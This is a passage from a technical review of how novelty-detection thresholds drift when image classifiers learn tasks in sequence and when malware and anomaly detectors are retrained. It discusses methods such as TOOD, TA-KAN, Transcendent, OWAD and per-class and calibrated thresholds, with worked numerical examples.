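The correlations alone are weak evidence for a separate mechanism. An r of 0.365 with a p-value of 0.27 implies about eleven data points, so the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.3 to 0.8. That range overlaps the interval for the accuracy correlation, which runs from about 0.6 to 0.97. Tracking the scores themselves gives stronger evidence.

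### The confidence gap and manifold crowding

ElAraby and colleagues followed a network trained on CIFAR-10 with iCaRL, a method that replays stored images. They leave out the minus sign in the energy, so a high energy means an image is familiar. The mean energy of images from the first task fell from about 18 to about 6 by the fifth task, while the energies of unseen images stayed between 6 and 8 throughout. The network still labelled first-task images accurately, but AUROC for that task dropped by 35 points.

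Training on a new task raises the logits of the new classes. Replaying a few old images keeps the old logits in the right order but doesn't maintain their size, so they shrink relative to the new ones. This has been called the confidence gap. A threshold fixed after the first task would then flag more and more of that task's own images as novel.

Distance detectors have a different problem, which ElAraby and colleagues call manifold crowding. New classes move into parts of the feature space that used to be empty, so an unseen image ends up with familiar neighbours. In the same CIFAR-10 sequence, the median distance from an unseen image to the nearest familiar one fell from 2.20 to 1.59, or 28%, while the features of old tasks drifted little. Some of that fall is automatic, because adding images to a collection can only shorten the distance to the nearest one if nothing else moves, as with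 the class averages added to NNO. Crowding would make a distance gate with a fixed threshold miss novel images, even though the same round of training can make an energy gate flag too many images.

In a real network, the output layer grows and the classes come to overlap at the same time. To separate these effects, ElAraby and colleagues built a small artificial problem in which the classes were 16 clusters of points on a sphere and the unseen points lay at its centre. When they kept the data fixed and let only the output layer grow, the energies of the newest and oldest tasks drifted about 18 units apart. When they forced the clusters to overlap, AUROC fell to about 50%. This was a single run, but it supports the claim that either effect alone is enough to spoil detection.

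### Correcting the energy task by task

Rescaling all the energies can't repair the AUROC, because it leaves their order unchanged. The TOOD correction works on each task's energy separately, in four steps:

1. For each task t, compute an energy from the logits of that task's classes alone: E_t(x) = log of the sum of exp(logit) over the classes of task t.
2. Run a small calibration set of images from task t through the network and record their average E_t, written μ_t. Where the learning method has a replay buffer, that buffer is the calibration set.
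3. Shift each task's energy by (μ_ref − μ_t), where μ_ref is the average for the newest task.
4. Take the largest of the shifted energies as the familiarity score.

A second version replaces the mean with the median and rescales each task's energy by its spread. The main experiments add half the difference between the two largest energies to the score, because a familiar image should stand out in one task. The correction needs no further training and no information about which task a test image belongs to.

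Suppose a network has learned an old task and then a new one, and its calibration averages are 5.5 for the old task and 15.5 for the new. Step 3 adds the difference, 10, to every old-task energy. The table leaves out the extra half-difference.

| Image | Old-task energy | New-task energy | Combined energy | Combined, halved | After TOOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, old class | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 16 |
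| Familiar, old class | 5 | 1 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 15 |
| Familiar, new class | 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 8.0 | 16 |
| Familiar, new class | 2 | 15 | 15.0 | 7.5 | 15 |
| Unseen | 1 | 7 | 7.0 | 3.5 | 11 |
| Unseen | 0 | 8 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 10 |
| AUROC | | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The combined energy puts both unseen images above both old-class images. Halving it, or adding the same constant for every image, doesn't change that. The per-task shift raises the old-class images by the full 10 points because their largest energy is in the old task. The unseen images get their combined energy from the new task, so the shift raises them by only 4 and 2 points.

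The correction fails for an unseen image that resembles an old class. An image with energies of 5.5 and 3 would have a combined energy of about 5.6, well below both new-class images. After the shift, its combined energy would be 15.5, higher than that of one of the new-class images.

The buffer averages may also be biased, because the network has trained on the buffered images. These images probably have higher energies than fresh images of the same classes, which would make the shift for old tasks too small. The network has also just trained on the newest task, so μ_ref may be too high as well, and the shift could end up either too small or too large. ElAraby and colleagues found that detection stopped improving once the CIFAR-10 buffer reached 50 to 100 images. A buffer that large limits sampling noise but does not remove this bias.

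### Where the correction helped

The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, of the mean-shift version of TOOD, averaged over the whole sequence and all outlier sets. The last column gives the AUROC for the highest softmax probability with no correction.

| Images and tasks | Learning method | Energy | Energy with TOOD | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 5 tasks | DER | 61.2 | 69.3 | 69.0 |
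| | BiC | 67.2 | 71.6 | 68.3 |
| | LwF | 72.2 | 73.2 | 66.3 |
| | iCaRL | 65.9 | 66.5 | 63.0 |
| | WA | 78.1 | 78.3 | 74.2 |
| CIFAR-100, 10 tasks | BiC | 65.6 | 68.4 | 64.8 |
| | iCaRL | 58.1 | 58.4 | 61.5 |
| | WA | 71.9 | 71.7 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet, 100 tasks | BiC | 59.2 | 65.2 | 57.7 |
| | DER | 70.2 | 71.4 | 62.4 |
| | WA | 70.1 | 65.7 | 62.8 |

The correction's largest gain is 8.1 points, for the replay method DER, but this only brings the energy score level with plain softmax. Softmax probabilities don't change when every logit shifts by the same amount, so they may be less prone to drift. For BiC, which corrects the output layer's bias towards new classes, corrected energy beats both uncorrected energy and plain softmax.

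For iCaRL, the illustrated example overstates TOOD's average benefit. ElAraby and colleagues follow the first task through the CIFAR-10 sequence and show TOOD recovering most of a 35-point loss. Averaged over all tasks and stages, the gain is 0.6 points, less than the variation between random seeds. The shift that helps the first task does little for recent ones and can hurt them, as the 15.5 example shows.

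On ImageNet the correction lowered WA's result by 4.4 points, although ElAraby and colleagues describe the change as marginal. They expect little benefit when the learning method keeps its output scale steady, and WA already balances the output weights of old and new classes. That would explain a lack of improvement but not a drop, and the ImageNet results come from one run. All three ImageNet networks were also poor classifiers, with average accuracy between 27% and 31%.

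It is also hard to predict which methods need the correction. ElAraby and colleagues class BiC as low-drift when discussing the optional half-difference term, but as drift-sensitive when discussing ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, WA gained nothing from the correction with the usual network but 7.4 points with a vision transformer. An engineer would do better to compare the per-task averages directly, since the calibration images already provide them.

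The correction doesn't reduce crowding. Applying the same normalisation to distances lowered AUROC by 0.76 points on average. Ten epochs of fine-tuning with a method called BER, which does change the network, brought iCaRL's AUROC on CIFAR-10 to 73.5, compared with 66.5 for TOOD. On CIFAR-100, however, iCaRL did slightly worse with BER than with no correction.

### Learning without stored images

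TOOD needs images from every old task, but some systems can't keep any because of privacy or memory limits. Udayangani, Salim and colleagues (2026) work under that restriction in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Continual Learning*. They use the next task's test images as the novel ones, so each outlier set stops being novel once the model learns that task, as it would for a real gate.

Their system starts from a pre-trained vision transformer whose weights never change. For each task it learns a few extra input vectors, called prompts, and keys that help match an image to the right prompts. For the classifier on top, they first tried a Kolmogorov–Arnold network (KAN), which passes each feature through a row of bell-shaped functions and learns how to weight them. Each function responds only to nearby values, so training on one region disturbs the others less. The KAN improved accuracy much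 more than detection. When they tested each old task separately against unseen images, detection was clearly worse for the oldest tasks. Since the transformer's weights hadn't changed, this bias towards recent tasks must come from the parts trained on top of it.

Their remedy, TA-KAN, gives earlier tasks narrower bells. One spacing unit from its centre, a bell one unit wide still responds at 61% of its peak, while a bell half as wide responds at 14%, so a narrower bell separates an old class more sharply from nearby inputs. The widths rise in equal steps from a chosen minimum for the first task to one for the latest. At test time, the model uses the keys to find the task an image most resembles and applies that task's width. A second component multiplies the softmax score by the image's similarity to its closest key.

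On CUB-200, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the full system reduced the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate from 63.5% to 55.8% on average and raised AUROC from 82.0% to 84.4%. The 12.57% average reduction that Udayangani and colleagues report is relative to the plain KAN; the drop is 7.7 percentage points. By the usual convention, in which familiar images score higher, this false positive rate is the share of novel images the detector misses when it wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones. Their introduction instead describes the errors as old familiar images flagged as novel. Gains were smaller on ImageNet-R, where a single class can include cartoons, sketches, graffiti and origami. The false positive rate there fell from 42.5% to 39.7% with five tasks and by less than a percentage point with forty.

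The width schedule requires the total number of tasks before training starts. That number is available in an experiment that divides a dataset into five parts, but not to a system that learns whatever turns up. Learning the widths instead did slightly worse than the plain KAN. The key similarity also shares a problem with NNO. If old keys stay where they are, each new task's keys can raise the highest similarity but never lower it, for familiar and unseen images alike, so a threshold on the product has no fixed meaning from one stage to the next.

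Even after correct recalibration, the bias towards recent tasks can concentrate false alarms in the old classes. Suppose half of the familiar images come from old tasks, with a mean energy of 6, and half from new tasks, with a mean of 18, and both groups have a standard deviation of 3. A threshold set on fresh images from both groups to give 5% false alarms overall will flag about 10% of old-task images and almost no new-task images.

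### Which combinations survive sequential training

TOOD's five learning methods and TA-KAN's three main datasets are small samples of what an engineer might use. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Continual Learning*, by Gupta, Balia and colleagues, covers more methods. It pairs 15 learning methods with 14 detectors and adds three techniques that train the network itself to detect better, for a total of 462 combinations. All the networks learned CIFAR-100 in 5, 10 or 20 tasks.

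The AUROC of the softmax score, in per cent, was as follows. DynamicER is a method that enlarges the network for each task.

| Learning method | 5 tasks | 10 tasks | 20 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all data so far | 74.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 |
| Replay | 67.2 | 64.8 | 63.9 |
| iCaRL | 67.7 | 62.8 | 56.1 |
| LwF | 65.4 | 61.3 | 56.7 |
| DynamicER | 63.9 | 58.3 | 54.0 |

A network that retrains on everything does not get worse when the same classes arrive in more, smaller portions, but the others do. The decline therefore comes from learning in sequence, not from how the test divides the classes into known and unseen.

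DynamicER was among the most accurate methods, averaging 60% accuracy in the ten-task sequence against 46% for LwF, but LwF had the better AUROC in all three columns. Gupta and colleagues conclude that a strong continual learner is necessary for good detection but not sufficient. Simple scores computed from the outputs, such as the softmax probability, the largest logit and the energy, were the most reliable across learning methods. Detectors that store feature statistics varied much more. Mahalanobis distance did poorly almost everywhere but well with iCaRL, which classifies by distance to class averages.

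Gupta and colleagues say that detectors that store statistics must be calibrated after every task, by which they mean refitting the detector, not resetting its threshold. Their code overwrites some settings using only the newest task's data. For Mahalanobis distance, it adds statistics for the new classes without recomputing those of the old ones, so the old statistics describe features that the network no longer produces. Aljundi and colleagues had described the same staleness.

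Training with outliers gave mixed results. Outlier Exposure trains the network to be unsure about a large collection of unrelated images. In the ten-task sequence, it raised the AUROC of plain replay by 6.9 points with almost no loss of accuracy, but it cut iCaRL's accuracy by 33 points and its AUROC by 7.6. It is the technique most vulnerable to an outlier set going out of date, because if a class in the collection later has to be learned, the network must first undo its training to be unsure about it.

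### A new score function at every stage

A threshold would become outdated even if the logits never drifted, because most scores depend on the number of classes or tasks. For example, a familiar image might have a logit of 5 for its own class and 0 for every other, while an unseen image has 0 for all of them. As before, a higher score means a more familiar image.

| Known classes | Softmax, familiar image | Softmax, unseen image | Energy, familiar image | Energy, unseen image |
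|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.10 | 5.1 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 5.5 | 4.6 |

A softmax threshold of 0.8 that works with ten classes can flag a familiar image as novel once there are a hundred, while an energy threshold of 4 can accept an image from an unseen class as familiar. Both errors come from keeping the threshold fixed as classes are added, not from a fault in the network.

The score that Heidari and colleagues use also changes with each added task, because it subtracts the average log-likelihood under the other tasks. A threshold set for one number of tasks is therefore not guaranteed to hold for the next. In their analysis, if the task likelihoods all have the same variance σ² and the same pairwise correlation ρ, the score for a given task has variance σ² × t(1 − ρ)/(t − 1) with t tasks. For ρ = 0.5, the standard deviation falls from σ with two tasks to 0.73σ with twenty.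 If the scores are normal and their mean stays fixed, the false-alarm rate for a threshold 1.645σ below the mean falls from 5% to about 1%. The formula covers one fixed task, but the detector takes the maximum over tasks, so the formula indicates the direction of the change and not its exact size.

In their default router, all classes also share one covariance estimate. Updating it can change the likelihoods of old images even though the weights from earlier tasks stay frozen.

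The threshold adjustment is known exactly for a separate rule in Heidari and colleagues' system, which depends on the gap between an image's two best task scores. Subtracting the average of the other tasks multiplies that gap by t/(t − 1), where t is the number of tasks. The factor is 2 with two tasks and 1.05 with twenty. A threshold defined as a quantile of the gaps is multiplied by the same factor, so every decision stays the same, but a fixed numerical threshold must be multiplied by t/(t − 1) to preserve those decisions.

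### Thresholds chosen after the fact

None of the five papers reports, among its main results, how the false alarm and miss rates change when a threshold set at one stage is kept at the next. AUROC is computed without choosing a threshold. The detection error that Aljundi and colleagues use is the lowest that any threshold could achieve on the test images. The other four papers report the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate, with the threshold recomputed from the scores of labelled test images at each evaluation.

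Suppose images from the first task have a mean energy of 18 at the start and 6 at the end, while unseen images stay at a mean of 7, and each group has a standard deviation of 3. At the start, flagging images with energy below 13.1 catches 98% of unseen images, with false alarms on 5% of first-task images.

| At the end of the sequence | Threshold | False alarm rate, first task | Detection rate | AUROC |
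|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold kept | 13.1 | 99% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Threshold reset for 5% false alarms | 1.1 | 5% | 2% | 0.41 |

A benchmark would give a result like the second row, where the gate misses nearly everything, but the gate in use would behave like the first row and send almost every old image for relearning. ElAraby and colleagues say that a threshold set after the first task would reject images from old tasks. The fall in energy makes that very likely, but they don't report the rejection rate.

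A gain in AUROC also does not show that the corrected scores stay in one place. TOOD aligns every task's energies with the newest task's average, which changes with each new task. ElAraby and colleagues tested other reference tasks and found that AUROC differed by at most 0.00015, as one would expect, since changing the reference moves all the scores together. But the reference matters when the threshold is fixed. In the earlier example, a threshold of 13 separates all four familiar images from both unseen ones. If the reference average were 20 instead of 15.5, every corrected score would rise by 4.5, so the unseen images would score 15.5 and 14.5 and the gate would pass both. Using a constant recorded after the first task as the reference would remove this shift without lowering AUROC.

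The correction might not remove all of the drift, because the TOOD score is a maximum over tasks. Each added task gives an unseen image another chance to look familiar, as each added class did in NNO.

Testing for this would take little extra work because ElAraby and colleagues already rescore saved versions of each network after every task. They could set a threshold on held-out images after the first task and count the errors at each later version using the same threshold, then repeat the count with the threshold reset from a fresh calibration set.

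## Security classifiers: what happens to the threshold at each retraining

Researchers who build malware detectors have come closer to running that test, because their data has dates on it. Malware authors keep changing their software to avoid detection, so a detector trained on one year's apps does worse on the next year's, and companies retrain often. In careful evaluations, researchers train the detector on early months and count its errors on later ones.

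In security papers, "reject" means what "flag" meant in earlier sections. The detector leaves a doubtful app unclassified and sends it to an analyst, whose label can be used in the next round of training.

### Comparing an app with its predicted class

Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017), in *Transcend*, wanted a warning that a malware classifier was going out of date before its accuracy fell. Their framework compares apps seen in deployment with those the model trained on. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Transcending TRANSCEND*, worked out the theory, corrected the evaluation and built a cheaper version called Transcendent. It handles each app in four steps:

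1. The classifier predicts a class, such as malicious or benign.
2. A nonconformity score measures how unlike that class the app is. For a random forest, in which many decision trees vote, it can be the share of trees that disagree with the prediction. For a linear support-vector machine, which separates the classes with a flat boundary, it is the negative of the distance to the boundary, so apps right beside the boundary score highest.
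3. The p-value is the share of calibration apps from the predicted class that score at least as high. This is the conformal p-value without the added ones.
4. Transcendent rejects the app if the p-value is below the threshold for that class.

One problem with retraining is that it can change the scale of a model's scores. P-values remove this problem if the new model rescores the calibration apps. Even if all its scores are twice as large, the p-values stay the same. As long as exchangeability holds, a threshold of 0.10 keeps rejecting about 10% of familiar apps.

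Transcendent sets its thresholds to catch the classifier's mistakes, as Hahn and colleagues did with their welding detector, rather than to get a particular false alarm rate. It divides the calibration apps into those the classifier got right and those it got wrong, and looks for the thresholds that best separate the two groups. In the main experiments, it tries random pairs of thresholds and, among those that reject less than 15% of the calibration apps, keeps the pair with the highest F1 on accepted apps.

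A p-value based on distance from the decision boundary can miss novel inputs, because an input can be far from both the boundary and the training data. A new kind of malware can land well inside the benign region and get a high p-value, so the gate accepts it although nothing like it was in the training set.

### What a refit costs

The calibration scores have to come from a model that wasn't trained on the calibration apps. Transcend did this by removing one training app, training a classifier on the rest, scoring the removed app, and repeating for every app. Barbero and colleagues estimated the computing time this would take on their data, where one training run takes about ten minutes, and compared it with three methods they built that need less computation.

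| Method | How it gets calibration scores | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Trains one classifier per training app | 1.9 years (estimated) |
| Approximate | Leaves out a tenth of the apps at a time and pools the scores | 46.1 hours |
| Cross-conformal | Keeps ten classifiers, each with its own held-out tenth, and takes a majority vote | About 36 hours |
| Inductive | Holds back one part of the data and trains once on the rest | 11.5 hours |

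Repeating the original procedure every month would keep about 23 processors busy all year. The inductive method can keep up with daily retraining, and the cross-conformal method takes no more wall-clock time if its ten parts run in parallel. However, the inductive method never trains the classifier on the data it holds back, and its results depend on how the data happens to be split.

The time needed to find the thresholds also grows quickly with the number of classes. Transcend tried every combination on a grid. With 100 candidate values per class, that means 10,000 combinations for two classes and 10^20 for ten, which makes a full grid search impractical for a learner that keeps adding classes. Barbero and colleagues found that 10,000 random trials reached the same F1 (0.99) as a grid of 1.3 million combinations, but the random thresholds left about 50% more errors among the accepted apps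 (3,259 against 2,187).

A refit also needs labels, because the search has to know which predictions were wrong. Barbero and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 apps a day. The inductive method has to split the newest labels between training and calibration. If the engineer uses them all for training, the p-values for this month's apps are calculated against last year's apps.

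### Four years on one set of thresholds

Transcend's original evaluation simulated change by training on one malware collection and testing on a mixture that included another. This made the test too easy, because the two collections differed far more than real malware does from one period to the next. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between distributions, was 697 between training and test malware, compared with an average of 190 in data that Barbero and colleagues took from a single app archive.

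Their own test used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from 2014 to 2018. They trained a linear support-vector machine and set the thresholds on the 2014 apps, then applied both unchanged to apps from the next 48 months. The table gives the area under the F1 curve for that period.

| Calibration method | No rejection | Accepted apps, thresholds on p-values | Accepted apps, thresholds on the classifier's probabilities |
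|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.53 |
| Inductive | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.39 |
| Cross-conformal | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.53 |

Without rejection, the classifier became worse than random in under a year. With p-value thresholds from the approximate or inductive method, F1 on the accepted apps stayed above 0.8 for two years. Thresholds on the classifier's own probabilities hardly helped. These probability thresholds worked much better on PDF files from a five-week period, where little changed, so the advantage of p-values seems to come mostly from handling change.

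The tradeoff was a rising rejection rate, which started near the 15% allowed in calibration and increased each year. Rejections averaged 26 apps a day, compared with about 20 implied by the calibration limit. Barbero and colleagues suggest treating the rise as a signal to retrain. They also tried the reverse, minimizing rejections while keeping F1 at 0.8 or more on the calibration set. Rejections then stayed under 10%, but F1 drifted.

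For the approximate and inductive methods, F1 on the rejected apps was exactly zero in every month, which means the classifier would have caught none of the rejected malware. Barbero and colleagues conclude that it would have got every rejected app wrong, but F1 doesn't show this because it ignores benign apps that a classifier correctly passes. The dataset contains roughly 14 malicious apps a day, so at least 12 of the 26 daily rejections were benign, and F1 doesn't measure how many of those would have been false alarms.

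This experiment shows how a frozen gate's performance changes over time, which helps in deciding when to refit. Nothing was retrained, so there was no second model on which to check whether new thresholds restore the old error rates.

### Testing whether normal behaviour has shifted

Some security systems are novelty detectors in the strict sense. They are trained only on normal network traffic or system logs and report whatever deviates. New kinds of attack don't make such a detector obsolete, but a software patch or a new device can change what is normal and set off thousands of false alarms.

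*Anomaly Detection in the Open World* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes OWAD, a system that tests for such a shift before changing anything. The test compares a batch of old, known-normal inputs with a batch of new ones.

1. OWAD converts each output of the detector into a false alarm rate. If the detector gives an input a normality of 0.92, and 3% of the known-normal inputs have a lower one, the converted value is 0.03. That is close to a conformal p-value. Han and colleagues fit a rising line with several bends through these points, using a standard method called isotonic regression.
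2. It makes a histogram of the converted values for each batch and measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two.
3. A permutation test mixes the batches, splits them again at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a divergence at least as large as the real one. If that happens less than 5% of the time, OWAD reports a shift.

The conversion matters because raw outputs bunch together. When nearly every input has a normality above 0.9, a histogram of the raw values puts nearly all of them in the last bar, which hides changes among them. On network traffic from two different periods, the test missed the shift with raw outputs (p = 0.13) but detected it after conversion (p < 0.01). On supercomputer logs, conversion lowered p from 0.06 to below 0.01.

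There is weaker evidence that OWAD avoids false alarms when nothing has changed. Han and colleagues tested this by comparing a period's data with a random subset of the same data, so the two could hardly have differed. In deployment, the old batch is at first the training set, so some of the difference between old and new batches may come from overfitting rather than from drift.

If the test finds a shift, OWAD picks a small number of new inputs that, together with the old ones still worth keeping, reproduce the new histogram. Analysts label only these and discard any attacks among them. The model then trains on the rest, with a penalty for changing weights that matter for old behaviour that is still normal. On the supercomputer logs, one update with labels for at most 30% of one batch cut false alarms two periods later from 6,585 to 2,519, and missed anomalies from 39 to 35.

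OWAD updates the model and leaves the detection rule unchanged. For the logs, the rule flags any event outside the nine the model ranks as most likely to come next, so the counts above show a fixed rule working better after an update. For network traffic and user logins, Han and colleagues report the area under the ROC curve. They say error rates at a single threshold depend too much on which threshold is chosen, but a security team still has to choose one.

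They also tried OWAD on logs from the control systems of a Chinese power grid, with a separate model for each device.

| Device | False alarms, week 1 | Week 9 | Week 18, never updated | Week 18, updated in week 9 | Test result in week 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 25 | 79 | No update | No shift (p = 0.257) |
| B | 45 | 1,027 | 1,678 | 154 | Shift |
| C | 68 | 3,071 | 3,103 | 98 | Shift |

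The updates clearly helped devices B and C. On device A, false alarms rose more than fivefold, yet the shift test detected no shift. The test compares whole distributions, so it can miss a change at the extreme end, where false alarms occur. If the false alarm rate rises from 0.1% to 0.6% and nothing else changes, a histogram with ten equal bars shows one bar growing from 10% to 10.5%. Seventy-nine false alarms may be tolerable, but a team that relies on the shift test to keep its threshold calibrated should also count alarms.

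### Retraining every month

*AURORA* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) examines how repeated retraining affects a malware classifier's confidence. It tests four Android malware classifiers on three datasets covering different years. Each model first trains on a year of labelled apps. It then retrains every month, after receiving labels for the 50, 100, 200 or 400 apps whose predictions are least certain.

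Alongside this, they simulated a gate with a monthly quota of between 100 and 1,500 rejections. At the start of each month, the gate takes its threshold from the unlabelled scores of earlier months and holds it until the month ends. Three of their measures bear on the threshold:

- Quota error is the average distance between actual and intended rejections, as a percentage of the quota. If the quota is 400 and the gate rejects 600 apps one month and 200 the next, the error is 50%.
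- Worst monthly loss is the largest fall in F1 that rejection caused in any month. Rejecting apps should raise F1 on the rest, but if the gate rejects malware that the classifier would have caught, F1 falls.
- The area under the risk–coverage curve measures ranking. The curve shows the error rate on accepted apps as the gate accepts more and more of them, starting with the most confident. A small area means that the errors come last.

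The results below are for DeepDrebin, a plain neural network, on the dataset with the most severe drift (apps from 2019 to 2021). Training starts with 4,800 of the first year's apps so that the old data doesn't outweigh the new.

| Labels per month | F1, no rejection | F1, accepted apps | Quota error | Worst monthly loss in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 69% | 80% | 60% | 26 points |
| 100 | 75% | 84% | 54% | 12 points |
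| 200 | 81% | 91% | 56% | 33 points |
| 400 | 84% | 94% | 52% | 34 points |

More labels greatly improved the classifier but made the gate only slightly more predictable. With 400 labels a month, the number of rejections was still off by half the quota on average, and in the worst month rejection lowered F1 by 34 points. The lowest quota error for any classifier and dataset in the main comparison was 30%. CADE, which scores an app by its distance from the centres of the known classes, once rejected more than 1,500 apps in a month with a quota of 400.

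Part of the quota error may come from how the simulation sets its thresholds. At the end of each month, the simulation adds that month's scores to a pool and then retrains the model, so the next month's threshold appears to be based on scores from older versions of the model. Rescoring the earlier months' apps with the new model would need no labels and would show how much of the error comes from changes in the model and how much from changes in the apps.

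A classifier that ranked its predictions well didn't always benefit from rejection. On the same dataset, with 50 labels a month and the whole first year of data, HCC's risk–coverage area was less than a third of DeepDrebin's (lower is better). Yet rejection lowered HCC's F1 from 75% to 69% and raised DeepDrebin's from 54% to 75%. Herzog and colleagues point out that the risk–coverage curve treats all errors alike, while F1 depends on which class they fall in. When malware is about a tenth of the apps, a gate can reject mostly correct malware verdicts, which lowers F1, with little effect on the overall error rate.

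They also found that CADE's mistakes were often close to the centres of its classes, where its distance score is lowest. No threshold can catch those mistakes, because the score ranks them among the most familiar inputs. The rejection results come from a simulation run after training, so they can't show what would have happened if the next model had been trained on labels for the apps the gate rejected.

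### When the mix of familiar inputs changes

A threshold can also go wrong when the familiar classes arrive in different proportions, even if neither the model nor any individual input changes. Guarrera, Jin and colleagues (2021) showed this for image classifiers in *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection*. The highest logit tends to be larger for some classes than for others, so a single threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate overall gives some classes a much higher rate and others a much lower one. When they drew random class mixes for calibration and testing, the overall rate deviated from 5%, and the deviation was larger when the two mixes were further apart.

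Suppose a network monitor receives two kinds of normal traffic, web browsing and large file transfers. Novelty scores have a mean of 0 for browsing and 1 for transfers, because transfers are rarer and the model fits them less well. Both have a standard deviation of 1. During calibration, 90% of the traffic is browsing, and a threshold of 1.84 gives a 5% false alarm rate overall. It flags 3.3% of the browsing and 20.2% of the transfers.

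| Browsing | Transfers | False alarms, one threshold | False alarms, one threshold per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 50% | 11.7% | 5.0% |
| 10% | 90% | 18.5% | 5.0% |

If the company starts sending its backups over this network, false alarms can more than triple even though every score distribution stays the same. An attacker could cause this on purpose by flooding the monitor with the normal traffic it scores as most unusual, until the people watching stop paying attention. Guarrera and colleagues mention this risk.

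Their remedy is to set each class's threshold at the 95th percentile of that class's scores. The last column shows these thresholds, 1.645 for browsing and 2.645 for transfers. Transcendent also uses a threshold for each class, but fits it to the classifier's errors.

Separate thresholds cause more misses among novel inputs that the monitor classifies as transfers. If novel inputs score 3 on average, again with a standard deviation of 1, the single threshold catches 88% of them. With one threshold per class, the monitor catches 91% of the novel inputs it classifies as browsing but only 64% of those it classifies as transfers.

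The remedy is also incomplete, because the gate has to use the predicted class. Suppose the classifier mistakes a tenth of the transfers for browsing, and half of these score above the browsing threshold. At calibration, 91 out of every 100 inputs look like browsing, and only one of those is really a transfer. Setting the browsing threshold for 5% false alarms on that group flags about 4.5% of the true browsing. If transfers become 90% of traffic, 19 inputs look like browsing and nine of them are transfers, so 26% of the group is flagged. The overall false-alarm rate rises to 9%, which is much better than 18.5% but still above 5%.

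Each time a system learns a new class, that class joins the familiar inputs and changes their mix. Per-class thresholds suit this well if each class has enough held-out examples. Fontanel and colleagues had about 15 images per class, and with so few, the 95th percentile is roughly the highest score.

### Keeping a customer's threshold the same across models

Companies that sell attack detectors have an additional problem because their customers set the thresholds. One customer may block everything that scores above 0.9 and send everything above 0.6 to an analyst. If the vendor ships a retrained model whose scores run lower, both rules stop working without warning. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, proposes tying each score to a fixed false alarm rate. Calibrated scores of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 always correspond to false alarm rates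 of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% on benign inputs. The vendor fits a new conversion from raw to calibrated scores with each release, and customers keep their existing settings.

Berlin, who works at Cisco, builds the conversion from benign inputs alone:

1. The new model scores n benign inputs, and the scores are sorted.
2. Each score gets a false alarm rate according to its rank. The k-th highest is assigned (k − 0.3175)/(n + 0.365), a standard correction for the fact that k/n overstates the rate on fresh inputs.
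3. A first curve, made of straight segments that never change direction, gives the raw score that corresponds to any false alarm rate.
4. The method reads about 10,000 points off this curve, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale so that rare events get as much detail as common ones. Each point pairs a raw score with the calibrated score that the fixed scale assigns to that false alarm rate.
5. A second curve through these pairs turns raw scores directly into calibrated ones. Only this curve ships with the model, in a file of under 200 kilobytes.

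The correction in step 2 makes little practical difference. With 50,000 benign inputs and a target of 0.1%, it shifts the estimate by about 0.6%, whereas chance alone can shift it by 28% either way, since only about 50 inputs lie above the threshold. Berlin gives a rule for the number of benign inputs needed:

n ≈ 4 / (r² × p)

where p is the target false alarm rate and r is the tolerated relative error. Getting 0.1% to within a quarter takes 64,000 benign inputs. A novelty gate with a 5% target needs only 1,280 for the same relative precision, or 8,000 to get within a tenth.

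Berlin tested the method on a public set of 284,807 credit-card transactions, 492 of them fraudulent. He trained a simple classifier on 30% of the transactions, used 59,706 benign transactions from the remainder for the conversion, and kept another 139,315 for checking.

| Calibrated score | Intended false alarm rate | Raw score | Rate on held-out transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10% | 0.0008 | 10.05% |
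| 0.30 | 1% | 0.0036 | 1.02% |
| 0.50 | 0.1% | 0.0207 | 0.1005% |
| 0.70 | 0.01% | 0.9993 | 0.0093% |

Customers shouldn't set thresholds on the scores in the raw column. Reducing false alarms from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand raises the raw threshold from 0.02 to 0.9993, and another model would have different values. The held-out rates are very close to the intended ones, but the last is based on only 13 false alarms, so the true rate could be between 0.005% and 0.016%. Scores much above 0.7 are extrapolated from the curve beyond the data. Checking the 0.001% rate to within half its value would take about 1.5 million benign inputs.

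The test does not include a model update. It uses one model and one random split of the transactions, so the calibration and checking data are alike by construction. The method builds each conversion separately, so there is no obvious reason it should fail for a second model on the same kind of data. But the claim in the title is about production, where the second model arrives later and the traffic may have changed by then.

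Berlin assumes that benign traffic is fairly stable while attacks change quickly. If that holds, a conversion fitted at release stays accurate until the next release. If benign traffic changes in between, a calibrated score of 0.5 no longer corresponds to a 0.1% false alarm rate, and nothing in the shipped file can detect the change. Han and colleagues saw false alarms on device C rise 45-fold in eight weeks with no update to the model, though that detector had learned from normal logs alone. The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of traffic. A vendor that calibrates on traffic pooled from all its customers sets the rate for the pool as a whole, so a customer who mostly moves large files could get several times the advertised number of alarms.

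The method also doesn't improve detection. At a 0.1% false alarm rate the classifier caught 83% of the fraud, but the method would give a much worse classifier the same scale. Berlin treats detection as a separate check, in which the vendor compares the candidate models' detection rates at the same false alarm rate before release.

Most of the construction carries over to a novelty detector. It needs only familiar inputs, which an engineer already has, and it works with any score that rises with unfamiliarity. It ranks inputs in the same order as the original score, apart from ties. Several gates can also share one scale. For example, a system might store inputs above 0.1 and ask a person about those above 0.3, and keep both thresholds through every retraining.

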